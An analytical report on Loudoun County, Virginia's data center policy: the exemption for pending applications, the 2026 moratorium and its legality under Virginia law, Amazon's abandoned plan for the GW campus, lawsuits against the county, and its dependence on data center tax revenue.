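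Press accounts sometimes confuse this exemption with the moratorium. FOX 5 DC reported in September that the projects "were grandfathered in before a moratorium on data centers took effect", but the supervisors did not adopt a moratorium until November. The resolution exempts the projects from the special exception requirement but does not protect them from a later halt on applications. Still, the moratorium seems not to apply to them, because ServerNews reported three days after the vote that they could still use the simpler procedure.

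### What a project needs to keep the exemption

The board settled most of the terms on 4 March 2025, two weeks before it adopted the resolution. The county had 41 data center applications pending, as Pampaloni reported in *Board Favors Grandfathering Data Center Resolution* (2025), and the supervisors had just met privately with their lawyers. Tim Hemstreet, the county administrator, recorded the board's instructions to staff in *Action Report of the March 4, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (2025).

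A project was exempt only if the county had accepted its application by 12 February 2025, the night of the board's public hearing on the new rule. The instructions include applications accepted on 12 February, but the county's web page gives the cutoff as "prior to" that date. Kershner proposed moving the cutoff to 18 March, which would have extended the exemption to companies that applied after the hearing, but only Umstattd supported him.

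The project also had to be more than 500 feet from homes, so a building could meet the zoning ordinance's 200-foot setback and still need a special exception, even if the company had applied years earlier. According to Hemstreet, this condition applied only to administrative applications, which staff decide. The board votes on rezonings and other legislative applications anyway, so supervisors could consider the distance from homes then. But McGuireWoods says the final resolution applied the 500-foot limit to both kinds of application.

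A company must also pursue its application "diligently," which should prevent an owner from filing a rough plan and keeping it pending for years to preserve the right to build. The instructions set no deadline, so staff have to use their judgment. A company that takes six months to answer the county's engineers may have lost interest, or it may be waiting for Dominion to promise it electricity.

Finally, the company can't make a "substantial modification" to the project. Under the best-known part of the definition, a project loses the exemption if its floor area increases by more than 5 percent. A 400,000-square-foot project could grow to 420,000 square feet and keep the exemption, but at 425,000 it would need a special exception. Turner told Murph that a data center can no longer be built by right after any substantive change.

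The supervisors told staff to count changes in land and use as well. If the company bought the lot next door for a stormwater pond and added it to the application, it could lose the exemption without enlarging the building. A limit on floor area does not limit electricity, so a company could probably redesign the same 400,000 square feet for equipment that draws far more power and still qualify.

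The supervisors argued for some time about the 5 percent figure, and McGuireWoods reports that the county will reconsider it in Phase 2. The Planning Commission should get the Phase 2 draft text in February 2027, according to the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy (2026).

Another instruction protected landowners whose projects the board had approved since adopting the new zoning ordinance in December 2023. Staff were to treat those approvals as if they already included a special exception for a data center. Some companies outside the group of 23 may therefore be able to build without another vote.

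### A narrow vote, and who changed sides

Most speakers on 18 March 2025 talked about the exemption rather than the end of by-right approval, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments*. The board adopted the resolution five to four. Janney reports that Turner, TeKrony, Briskman and Sylvia Glass voted no, although Turner had proposed the instructions two weeks earlier.

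Randall had missed the earlier meeting. She must have voted for the exemption, because all nine supervisors voted and she is not among the four opponents Janney names. That same night, she told colleagues how many residents wanted the county to stop building data centers. Turner put the number of exempted applications at 24, out of the 41 that had been pending.

The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy had argued that the county needed no exemption. It said that the 2023 ordinance had already made large concessions to pending applications, and that state law separately protects landowners who have a vested right to finish a project. If the group is right about state law, the resolution mattered most to companies that had applied but had not yet acquired a vested right. Companies with a vested right could have continued without the resolution, though perhaps only after a lawsuit.

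### The attempt to end the exemption

On 1 September 2026, Briskman and TeKrony asked the board to make the remaining 23 projects go through the same hearings and final vote as new ones. One report by FOX 5 DC describes the proposal this way, while another describes an expiration date for the projects' exemption. The descriptions are compatible, because a project still unbuilt when its exemption expired would need a special exception.

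Under the proposal, the supervisors could still have approved all 23 projects, though each would have needed five votes. The second report says the proposal would have "halted" the projects, but it would not necessarily have done so.

Neighbors at the meeting asked for tighter restrictions and worried about the power grid and their utility bills. Michelle Jurgens, who lives near George Washington University's former campus in Ashburn, said she and her husband had thought about moving, "but then its like where do you go". Supporters of the industry said thousands of jobs and millions of dollars in investment were at stake. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition warned that uncertainty could damage the reputation of Loudoun's businesses, and others predicted a legal battle.

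The industry's complaint about uncertainty is stronger here than against the moratorium. A company that applies today has no promise from the county, but a resolution allowed these companies to continue if they met certain conditions. Some have presumably paid for engineering work because of it. The strength of the residents' case depends on the kind of harm. The administrative projects are all more than 500 feet from homes, which should reduce their noise and visual impact but does not reduce their demand on the grid.

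The exemption has no deadline, which gives Briskman and TeKrony a stronger argument than the general case against data centers. Exempting projects already in progress makes less sense if a company can keep the exemption for years without building. An expiration date would address that problem, and it would be easier to defend than immediate revocation if it gave companies a reasonable time to start construction.

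The board postponed its vote, and the proposal came back on 6 October. Opponents said it would change the rules for developers whose projects were already under way, according to *Loudoun County supervisors revisit data center project exemptions* (Umeh, 2026). It is unclear whether the supervisors then rejected the proposal or postponed it again. The exemption was still in force on 20 November, according to ServerNews, which said the county might end it later.

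If the four supervisors who opposed the exemption in 2025 still do, they need only one more vote.

### Amazon and the university campus

The data centers that worried Jurgens were not among the 23. George Washington University announced in February 2026 that it had sold its Virginia Science and Technology Campus, without naming the buyer or the price. In March its student newspaper, *The GW Hatchet*, identified the buyer as Amazon Data Services. Quartz's *In Ashburn, Virginia, campuses don’t just educate. They appreciate* reports that Amazon paid $427 million for about 122 acres, or $3.5 million an acre. The county had put the campus's fair market value at about $207 million, less than half what Amazon paid (Walter-Warner, 2026).

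George Washington University can keep programs on the campus for up to five years, according to its *Campus Transition*. The university said the sale would support its long-term finances.

County officials were surprised and angry. Buddy Rizer, who had spent years bringing data centers to Loudoun, said he had been trying for four or five months to meet with the university about rumors about the site. In WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW campus*, he called data centers a financial "godsend" but said "we don’t think data centers should be everywhere." Briskman said neither the university nor Amazon had spoken to her before the sale, according to Virginia Business.

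The campus is next to established neighborhoods, and its nursing school faces townhomes across the street. The supervisors had been trying to protect this kind of location since 2022.

On 28 July, six days after the board asked staff to prepare a moratorium, Amazon submitted a site plan for four data centers with more than 800,000 square feet of floor space. WTOP's *‘Concrete jungle’* (2026) describes opposition from residents and officials, and students also objected.

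Amazon applied more than 17 months after the grandfathering cutoff, so it could not have relied on the exemption for pending applications. It filed a site plan anyway, apparently because it thought it had an older right to build. According to Quartz, the deed authorizes a "data or information technology center" on the campus, but a deed does not override a zoning ordinance, so Amazon would also have needed a zoning argument. Ending the exemption for the 23 projects would not have settled whether Amazon could build.

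The two sides settled it without a court. On 20 October, Randall announced an agreement called Project Potomac Promise, alongside Joshua Weissman, a vice president at Amazon's cloud computing division. Residents and officials had wanted to avoid a long legal battle, according to Alnwick (2026), in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*. The terms, as Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026) gives them, require much more from Amazon than from the county:

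- Amazon withdraws its application and gives up any legal action to build data centers on the campus.
- It donates 25 acres, with a stated value of about $65 million, for a community arts center and an indoor sports facility.
- It pays $5 million into the county's housing fund.
- It seeks a rezoning of the remaining land for mixed-use development, including housing, in a district that bars data centers even by special exception.
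- The county fast-tracks the rezoning application.

The published terms include no payment or tax break for Amazon. The faster rezoning is still worth something, because Amazon could sell the land to a housing developer or develop it sooner. Randall also promised public meetings on the redevelopment, according to Hong (2026), in *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*. (A photo caption there has Amazon dropping the purchase itself. It had already bought the campus and is giving away only part of it.)

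Amazon will probably lose a lot of money on the site. The $65 million valuation of the donated land works out to $2.6 million an acre. At that price, the 97 acres Amazon keeps would be worth about $250 million, compared with the $427 million it paid for the whole campus. Both the gift and the remaining land may be worth less, because $2.6 million an acre is within the range Turner gave for land zoned for data centers, and the new zoning would not allow them.

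A long court fight would also have cost money, and Amazon has other reasons to stay on good terms with the county. Its future projects may need the supervisors' votes, and Weissman told Hong that the company had invested more than $63 billion in Loudoun since 2011. A loss of $200 million would be about 0.3 percent of that investment.

For this campus, the agreement goes further than the moratorium, which only delays applications. But the board still has to approve the rezoning. Randall expects that to take about a year even on the fast track, so it may not be complete until shortly after the moratorium ends in September 2027. Until the board approves the rezoning, Amazon's promise, rather than the new zoning, keeps data centers off the site.

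### How much can still be built

Companies can keep building data centers during the moratorium if they already have the approvals they need. County records give a very high upper limit on how much they could build. In February 2025, staff counted about 46 million square feet that companies had built or had building permits for, and another 61.5 million square feet of potential development, according to Janney. Staff called the second figure "unconstrained" and warned that companies might never build that much, partly because of limits on electric transmission.

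Hong cites a more recent county figure of 56.5 million square feet in 233 existing buildings. If the additional 10.5 million came out of the 61.5 million, about 51 million square feet of potential development remains. That is nearly as much as the county has now, but it is not an estimate of what companies can build by September 2027, because some of the land now needs a special exception and a company can't build a large campus in a few months.

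The recent pace of growth is a better guide. The table uses both the 53 million square feet reported in July 2026 and the higher figure reported in October. It projects the growth rate based on each figure over the ten months left after the November vote.

| Latest total | Growth since February 2025 | Average per month | Ten months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million sq. ft. (July 2026) | 7 million in 17 months | 0.41 million | 4.1 million |
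| 56.5 million sq. ft. (October 2026) | 10.5 million in 20 months | 0.53 million | 5.3 million |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 4 million to 5 million square feet, or five to six times the size of Amazon's abandoned plan. The estimate is rough because the February 2025 total includes buildings that had permits but were not finished, and the later totals may leave them out. If so, companies have been building faster than the table suggests. A shortage of electricity could slow them down.

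The 23 exempt projects could add a similar amount, though not all by September. The county's average data center is about 240,000 square feet. If each project were one building of that size, the total would be 5.6 million square feet, or more if some are campuses. Many of the buildings that open during the moratorium will be ones that companies started before it. An exempt project that breaks ground in 2027 may not open until after the moratorium ends.

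## Whether a Virginia county may impose a moratorium

When the supervisors asked for a moratorium in July 2026, county attorney Leo Rogers told them that Virginia does not generally allow one. He said the state's Supreme Court had ruled against moratoria and that the exceptions were narrow, according to Venable. He gave the example of Virginia Beach, which delayed building permits during a water crisis. He also warned that a pause probably could not apply to data centers that staff approve without a board vote.

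In a notice to residents, Loudoun County said more bluntly that the board "does not have the legal authority to implement a moratorium" and cannot interfere with rights that owners have gained from earlier approvals. Yet in November seven supervisors voted for one. It is unclear what legal authority they relied on, so any assessment of the moratorium's legality has to start from the state code and a 1975 court decision.

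### Dillon's Rule

A Virginia county has only the powers that the state grants it, expressly or by necessary implication. Lawyers call this Dillon's Rule, after John Forrest Dillon, who set it out in a nineteenth-century treatise on municipal law. Virginia courts interpret ambiguous statutes against the locality, according to *Virginia Subdivision and Site Plan Law 2025* (2025), a legal guide. When Virginia revised its constitution around 1970, a state commission recommended dropping the rule for cities and some counties, but the General Assembly, the state legislature, refused.

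To defend its moratorium, Loudoun therefore has to find a law that allows one, not just show that no law forbids it. *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (Kiser, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kenny Boddye, a supervisor in neighboring Prince William County, asked the state to give local governments "explicit authority to defer decisions" on data centers while they study the effects. His request suggests he doubts that counties already have this authority, since he would have had little reason to ask if they clearly did.

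Without an express power to impose a moratorium, Loudoun would have to argue that the power is implied because the power to write zoning rules, or to decide on applications, necessarily includes the power to hold applications for a while.

Maryland counties have more freedom than Virginia counties because state law gives them home rule, a general authority over local affairs. In September 2025, the Prince George's County executive, Aisha Braveboy, ordered staff to stop accepting or processing permit applications for data centers until the end of the year, according to The BayNet's *Prince George’s County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025). Montgomery County also began its pause with an executive order. Both orders stopped permits, which staff issue under existing rules, and a Virginia county has the least power to stop a project at that stage.

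### Fairfax County's moratorium of 1974

Rogers was probably thinking of the Supreme Court of Virginia's 1975 decision in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne*. In the early 1970s Fairfax County, which borders Loudoun, was growing quickly and rewriting both its comprehensive plan and its zoning ordinance. On 7 January 1974 its board declared "emergency conditions" and adopted an Interim Development Ordinance that would last nearly 18 months, until 30 June 1975.

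During that time the county would not consider rezonings or accept applications for special exceptions, site plans or preliminary subdivision plats (maps showing how an owner will divide land into lots). Owners who already had approval could continue, and public facilities were exempt. The board wanted to prevent "a race of diligence", in which owners hurried to win approval before the new rules took effect. In January the board passed the ordinance without following the required procedures. In March it followed them and passed nearly the same text again.

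Several landowners submitted site plans or plats that fit the existing zoning. Staff rejected them solely because of the moratorium, and the landowners sued. Much of the evidence at the five-day trial helped the landowners. People had known for eleven months that a moratorium was possible, but filings had not increased significantly. Nobody showed that the new zoning would affect these landowners. Staff had also been making exceptions to reduce unfairness. Of the 152 plans and plats submitted after the moratorium began, they accepted 107 and rejected 45.

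The trial judge found that the county had no authority to impose the moratorium and no need for it, and ordered officials to accept the landowners' plans and process them promptly. The Supreme Court agreed that the county lacked the authority, which was enough to decide the case.

Fairfax had relied partly on its police power, a government's general power to protect health, safety and welfare. The court said that under Dillon's Rule a county has no such general power, and then examined the statutes. The subdivision law required officials to act promptly and let an owner go to court if they took more than 60 days over a plat. It did not provide for suspending applications. The zoning law listed what an ordinance could include, and one item was temporary zoning for newly annexed land. The legislature had evidently considered temporary measures but had not included a halt on site plans.

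The county's lawyers cited law review articles on why interim controls are useful. The judges did not dispute this, but they held that the legislature had struck "a delicate balance" between property rights and public welfare, and that only the legislature should change it.

The court also distinguished approving a site plan, which is ministerial, from zoning, which is legislative. An official must approve a site plan that meets the rules, and a court can order the official to do so. In zoning, an elected board uses its judgment, and the courts leave its decision alone as long as the decision's reasonableness is "fairly debatable".

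### What the court left undecided

The landowners had not challenged the parts of the Fairfax moratorium that covered rezonings and special exceptions, and the court wrote that it would "assume, without deciding" that those parts were valid. *The Recurring Quixotic Quest for Zoning Moratoria in Northern Virginia*, an article by the Virginia law firm Bean Kinney, states that the court has held zoning moratoria illegal. That claim is broader than *Horne* supports, because the court struck down only the halt on site plans and plats.

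Loudoun's moratorium seems to fall in the area the court left open. According to Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026), the county describes the 33 active applications as "legislative", meaning that the board votes on them. A moratorium limited to those applications would leave site plans alone, as Rogers had advised. The city of Chesapeake's pause also applies only to discretionary approvals, not to by-right projects, according to The Daily Signal's *Chesapeake Delays Data Center Applications*.

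The county's best argument starts from its express power to grant or refuse special exceptions. No company is entitled to one. If the board may refuse an application after two hearings, it can reasonably ask the company to wait while staff finish the standards the board will use. The moratorium ends on a fixed date, and the board can consider exceptions to the moratorium for applications that involve grid reliability, so the halt isn't quite a blanket refusal.

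A developer would answer that refusing an application and declining to consider it are different things. A company that gets a hearing can change its design, offer conditions and win over a fifth supervisor, but under the moratorium it can do none of this. The developer could also quote the county's own notice about considering each application on its merits. (The notice would not bind a judge, but the county's lawyers would have to explain why the county no longer believes it.)

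The developer's strongest point is that the reasoning in *Horne* is broader than the ruling. The court looked for a provision allowing a temporary halt, found none, and concluded that the county had no such power. A provision letting a county suspend special exceptions would be just as hard to find. But the court relied heavily on the duty to approve a site plan that meets the rules, and the board has no comparable duty to grant a special exception.

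The developer probably has the better argument, because under Dillon's Rule courts decide doubtful cases against the county. But the case is much closer than it would be if Loudoun had frozen site plans.

The supervisors might have been safer amending the zoning ordinance. They could have removed data centers from the list of special exception uses until Phase 2 was finished, then put them back under the new standards. State law plainly allows counties to amend their ordinances, and the court in *Horne* distinguished Fairfax's freeze from temporary rezonings that courts in other states had considered. But an amendment requires public notice and hearings, and a county that makes a mistake in these steps can lose in court. In Prince William County, a trial court found that officials had not given proper notice of a rezoning of about 2,000 acres for data centers. The case was on appeal in July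 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026).

### Whether electricity could justify an emergency

Loudoun might instead try to use the exception that Rogers mentioned, by arguing that its electricity shortage is comparable to Virginia Beach's water shortage. Vantage's long wait for grid power shows that Loudoun is short of electricity.

This argument has several weaknesses. The board is using the year to write zoning standards, which will not add power. Data centers already approved can still be built and connected to the same grid. And a city that runs short of water may be unable to serve the homes it has permitted, whereas Dominion can make a new data center wait for power.

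Fairfax had also declared an emergency, citing "unprecedented and rapid growth". The trial judge called its emergency ordinance arbitrary. The Supreme Court added that the zoning law had no provision for suspending site plans even "under exigent circumstances". The Virginia Beach exception therefore has no obvious basis beyond the practical point that a city can't supply water it doesn't have.

### Where the twelve months may come from

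The length of the moratorium may have come from a statutory deadline. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2286. Permitted provisions in zoning ordinances*, a county has at most 12 months to decide on a request to change its zoning ordinance or map, unless the applicant agrees to a longer wait or withdraws the request. Zoneomics' *Permits and Applications* reproduces one Virginia city's version, which requires a decision within "such reasonable time as may be necessary," up to 12 months.

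The county could argue that the legislature expected some applications to take a year, so holding one for a year breaks no rule. Backdating the moratorium to 15 September fits this argument, because no rezoning request filed after that date can reach its deadline while the moratorium lasts. If the 12 months had started with the vote on 17 November, a rezoning request filed on 16 September would have reached its deadline two months before the moratorium ended.

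The deadline for deciding an older rezoning request can fall during the moratorium. If a company applied in March 2026, the board has to decide by March 2027, halfway through the moratorium. A request filed on 1 October 2026 needs a decision by 1 October 2027, which leaves about two weeks after the moratorium ends for staff review and two public hearings. The county would need the applicant's consent to take longer.

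The wording is also a problem for the county. It allows "such reasonable time as may be necessary," up to 12 months, so officials are not entitled to 12 months in every case. They would have to explain why a particular application needed a year, but a moratorium delays every application for the same reason.

The 12-month limit also does not clearly apply to special exceptions, which change neither the zoning ordinance nor the zoning map. The imaginary company with twenty acres in the Industrial Park district does not need a rezoning, so it may have no 12-month deadline to enforce. But if the deadline doesn't apply, the county can't use it as authority for making the company wait.

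Developers often agree to wait longer than 12 months for a decision. Quantum Park, which has a 2023 case number, did not get its vote until October 2026. A developer that insists on the 12-month deadline can probably get a decision by then, but the supervisors may vote no. A lawsuit over the deadline would only lead to an earlier refusal for a campus like Spring Valley, which both the county's planners and the Planning Commission opposed.

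A new version of section 15.2-2286 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a lawsuit over the whole moratorium might involve both versions.

### Site plans and substations

Staff have much shorter deadlines. The Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2259. Designated agent to act on proposed final plat* gives the official in charge 60 days to approve or reject a plat in writing, and requires specific reasons for a rejection. A 2015 act, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2015), set the same deadline for site plans and required officials to identify all the deficiencies they could in the first submission, so that applicants would not learn of them one at a time.

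A 12-month halt on site plans would last about six times as long as that limit allows and would also conflict with *Horne*. The county's count of "legislative" applications suggests that the board had dropped site plans from the moratorium by November. If so, it removed the part that a developer could most easily have overturned.

Substations need a second kind of review. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2232. Legal status of plan*, the comprehensive plan controls the general location of public facilities, including those of utilities. If the plan does not already show a facility, the Planning Commission has to find that it is substantially in accord with the plan. If the commission does not act within 60 days, the law treats the facility as approved, unless the board has extended the deadline.

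So the board has an express power to delay here, which it lacks for site plans. Using that power on every substation at once for a year would still be risky, since the law provides for extending the time on a submission, not for suspending the review altogether. But an extension would prevent a substation from passing this review by default. Even if a substation did pass by default, the utility would still need any special exception that the zoning ordinance required before it could build.

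Virginia localities used to treat substations as routine utility projects, sometimes with little discretionary review, according to Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026). Phase 2 is also expected to cover how Loudoun approves substations.

### Vested rights

Some companies are safe from a change in the rules whatever happens to the moratorium. Section 15.2-2307, in the Code of Virginia's *Chapter 22. Planning, Subdivision of Land and Zoning*, protects a landowner's right to finish a project if three things are true:

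- The government has taken a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows the specific project. Approving a site plan counts, as does granting a special exception with conditions.
- The landowner has relied on that act in good faith.
- The landowner has taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial money on the project because of it.

Suppose the company with twenty acres won its special exception in June 2026 and then spent $3 million on engineering. It would probably have a vested right, which the board couldn't take away by adopting stricter standards in 2027. If the company had only applied, it would have no vested right, even if it had spent the same amount. Paying a high price for land in the hope of approval doesn't create a vested right either.

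It is harder to say whether the owners of the 23 exempt projects have vested rights. The board's resolution covered a group of applications and did not approve any particular building. An owner with an approved site plan has a good claim to a vested right. An owner whose site plan is still under review would have to argue that the resolution itself was a significant governmental act. This is perhaps why the supervisors wanted legal advice before they voted on ending the exemption.

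### What a developer could win

A company needs to do more than want to build in Loudoun to sue. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge allowed the developer to file again.

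In Loudoun, the claim would depend on how far the company had got:

| Company's position | Best claim | Main difficulty | Likely order if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan under review | *Horne* and the 60-day limit | The moratorium probably leaves site plans alone | Staff must process the plan |
| Rezoning pending for over 12 months | The deadline in section 15.2-2286 | The company may have agreed to wait | The board must vote |
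| Special exception pending or refused at the counter | No authority under Dillon's Rule | *Horne* left the question open | The county must consider the application |
| Project approved and money spent | A vested right | Proving that the spending relied on the approval | The company may finish under the old rules |

A court can sometimes go further and approve a project itself. In 1978 a company asked Henrico County to approve 197 apartments that the existing zoning allowed. The county failed to act in time, rezoned the land so that the apartments no longer qualified, and then rejected the plan. The trial court voided the rezoning and approved the plan, and the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld both decisions in *Board of Sup’rs of Henrico County v. Fralin and Waldron. Inc* (1981). But those apartments had met the rules in force when the company applied. A data center that needs a special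 exception has no such entitlement, so a judge would more likely send the application back to the supervisors.

A company would have difficulty winning money by claiming that the moratorium had taken its property without compensation. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. Loudoun's is much shorter, and owners can still use their land for other things.

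A lawsuit might also take too long to be useful. The Fairfax landowners won at trial about seven months after the moratorium there began, and the county's appeal continued into 1975, the year the moratorium was due to expire. If a developer sued Loudoun in January 2027 and the case moved at a similar pace, a trial judge might rule in late summer, a few weeks before the moratorium ended. Winning would only get the developer a place in the queue for a hearing before the supervisors it had just sued, so most companies have a good reason to wait, even if they think the moratorium is illegal.

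### The lawsuits so far

Two companies have sued the county and its board, but the lawsuits concern projects that the supervisors refused before they adopted the moratorium. *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported the lawsuits on 4 December. Voltgrid News gives the details, relying on reporting by the local newspaper Loudoun Now.

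Quantum Park LLC is seeking $184 million. On 20 October the board voted seven to two against letting it build on more of an approved campus along Loudoun County Parkway. Supervisor Sylvia Glass moved to deny the request on the grounds that the substations did not suit the uses planned for the area, the project did not fit the comprehensive plan, and the grid was already under strain. Umstattd and Kershner opposed her motion, as they had opposed ending by-right approval.

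Ox LLC wants $160 million, apparently over a substation near Old Ox Road that the board refused on 15 September, the same night it advanced the moratorium. Matthew Letourneau's motion cited the comprehensive plan and the strain that a "direct-connect" substation would add to the grid. The county announced that month that it had refused a substation for the Tech Park at Dulles, which it did not consider a grid reliability project. This may be the same one, but the announcement did not name Ox. (Voltgrid News gives the vote as 7-3, which is impossible on a board of nine. It also gives the total claim as $334 million, though the two amounts add up to $344 million.)

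These cases could test whether the board may count a shortage of electricity against a project. Randall said state law doesn't let the board refuse a data center *solely* for that reason, and both motions also cited the comprehensive plan. Everyone agrees that the board may refuse a special exception, so the judge only has to decide whether the refusal was fairly debatable. The county would be in a weaker position in a challenge to the moratorium, because it would first have to show that it had the power to act at all.

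These two companies' claims pose a greater financial risk to the county than a challenge to the moratorium would. A developer that defeated the moratorium would probably get its application considered sooner, while the two companies want more than a third of a billion dollars. It is unclear how they would justify such large sums. Virginia law allows damages when a locality bases a refusal on an unconstitutional condition, such as a demand it had no right to make in return for approval, but the reasons in the two motions do not appear to involve such a condition.

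In an email to constituents on 27 November, Umstattd wrote that paying both claims in full would be equivalent to a 20 percent increase in real estate tax bills. She had voted against the Quantum Park refusal, so she had some reason to stress what it might cost. She also wrote that a lawyer for several data center companies had requested all the board's emails about data centers after the moratorium vote, and that she expected more lawsuits.

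Supervisors had received threatening letters before that vote, but by 4 December the only reported suits were the two over refusals. A company that wants to challenge the moratorium itself may have only until 17 December 2026 to sue. Virginia gives people 30 days to contest a board's decision on a zoning amendment or a special exception, and a court might apply that limit to the vote of 17 November. If staff later refuse a company's application, the company could argue that its 30 days start with the refusal, or that the limit does not apply because the board never amended the zoning ordinance.

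## Tax revenue and the county's dependence on it

The two pending lawsuits could cost Loudoun about $344 million if the companies win everything they ask for. The county expects almost four times that amount in tax revenue from data centers this fiscal year. The way it taxes the buildings and the machines inside them determines how much of that revenue a moratorium puts at risk, and when.

### Two taxes on one building

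The first is the real property tax on land and buildings. The 2026 rate is $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, the same rate homeowners pay, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Assessors consider both a data center's size and how much electricity it can use. Assessments rose by about 25 percent in 2024, mostly because assessors assigned a higher value per megawatt, according to *Virginia* (2024), a notice to clients from the tax consultancy Ryan.

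The second is a yearly tax on computer equipment, at $4.15 per $100 of taxable value. Each company tells the county by 1 March what equipment it had there on 1 January and what it originally paid for it. The county taxes a percentage of that cost, and the percentage falls as the equipment ages. *Virginia Loudoun County property tax updates*, by another tax consultancy, DMA, gives the current percentages as 60 in the first year, then 45, 30, 15 and 10, and 5 from the sixth year on.

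Until 2026, the first-year figure was 50 percent. Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, changed the schedule after a consultant compared it with what used equipment is worth, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The rate stayed at $4.15, but the tax on a new server rose by a fifth.

Suppose the imaginary 100-megawatt data center had opened in 2026 with $1 billion of new servers. The table compares the equipment tax if the company never buys another server with the tax if it replaces a fifth of its servers every year at the same cost. It assumes the rate and the schedule don't change.

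| Tax year | Taxable share of the 2026 servers | Tax with no new servers | Tax if a fifth are replaced each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | $24.9 million | $24.9 million |
| 2028 | 45% | $18.7 million | $19.9 million |
| 2029 | 30% | $12.5 million | $16.2 million |
| 2030 | 15% | $6.2 million | $13.7 million |
| 2031 | 10% | $4.2 million | $13.3 million |
| 2032 | 5% | $2.1 million | $13.3 million |

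If the county valued the land and building at $500 million, the real property tax would add about $4 million a year.

Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that older data centers generate less tax, so the county has needed to keep approving new ones. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that revenue from existing data centers keeps rising as they upgrade to more expensive chips. Either can happen, depending on how much a company spends on replacing its servers. The tax falls by more than 90 percent in five years if the company adds no new servers, but by only almost half if it replaces them steadily. In that case the tax then levels off, because the servers are a mix of ages rather than all new, as they were in the first year. It rises again only if the company spends more on each round of replacements,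 as many have during the AI boom.

### The $1.3 billion

The county expects data centers to pay $417 million in real property tax and $879 million in equipment tax in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 July 2026, according to City Journal. The total is just under $1.3 billion. Data centers brought in $150 million in 2015 and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*.

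Estimates of the share of the county's revenue that comes from data center taxes range from 38 percent to almost half. They differ mostly because they divide by different revenue totals.

| Data center revenue as a share of | Share | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax revenue | Almost half | Not stated |
| All local tax revenue, about $2.9 billion | 45% | 2027 |
| General fund revenue, which includes money other than local taxes | 38% | 2026 |
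| The whole $5.4 billion budget, including schools | 24% | 2027 |

The 45 percent figure is the best measure of dependence because it compares the industry's taxes with all the taxes the county collects. It appears in City Journal and in *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a reading of the budget by the civic group Loudoun Coalition. The 38 percent general fund figure comes from Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Columbia Gorge News, a newspaper in the Pacific Northwest, cites county data that include both the 38 percent and the "nearly half" figures, which have different denominators. Marketplace's "almost 40%" of tax revenue is probably the general fund figure, mislabeled.

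Loudoun Coalition calculates that data centers provide 69 percent of the new tax revenue in the 2027 budget and that their payments are up 14 percent in a year. That increase is about $160 million, some of which may come from the new assessment schedule.

### What the county does with it

According to City Journal, the $1.3 billion exceeds what Loudoun spends on everything outside the school system, including police, courts, fire and rescue, libraries and parks. Data centers make little use of these services. Bader's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* quotes a county estimate that they pay $26 in tax for every $1 of services they use.

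The 2027 budget gives the schools the full $105 million increase they requested, raises pay for sheriff's deputies by an average of 8.75 percent and puts $29 million into the housing fund. The county has also been cutting taxes. Its real property rate was $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012, 48 cents higher than now. The lower rate saves the owner of a home assessed at the county average of $735,800 about $3,531 a year, according to Rizer's 2025 slides, *Workloads Watts Where They Land*.

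The $3,531 figure overstates how much data centers have helped that homeowner. Homes were worth less in 2012, soon after the housing crash, so the county needed a higher rate to raise the same amount. A homeowner's bill can also rise even when the rate falls. The board left the rate unchanged this year, but the average homeowner will still pay about $141 more because home values went up.

The county's own estimate is a better guide. Bader quotes the county as saying that the tax rate would be more than $1 without data centers. At exactly $1, the same homeowner would pay $1,435 more a year than now.

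Supervisor Kristen Umstattd estimated that the $344 million in lawsuits equals a 20 percent increase in real estate tax bills. At that rate, replacing all $1.3 billion in annual data center revenue would raise bills by about 75 percent, or nearly $4,500 for the average homeowner. The county's estimate is lower, presumably because a Loudoun without data centers would have spent less.

Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace at a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year "if that would stop the data centers". That would roughly cover the county's low estimate, or a third of the full amount, though many of her neighbors might not be willing to pay as much.

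### Whether the county relies on data centers too much

Juli Briskman told States Newsroom that the county had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers". The county had recruited them partly to end its reliance on residential property, which made up 81 percent of the tax base when Buddy Rizer arrived in 2007. Rizer told the Washington Examiner that the county lost about a third of its tax revenue when the housing bubble burst. By 2024, homes and businesses each made up about half the tax base.

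Data centers now make up 71 percent of business property in the county, according to Loudoun Coalition. Early in the pandemic, a slowdown in data center construction left the county with a $60 million budget shortfall, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center alley has lessons to teach* (2025).

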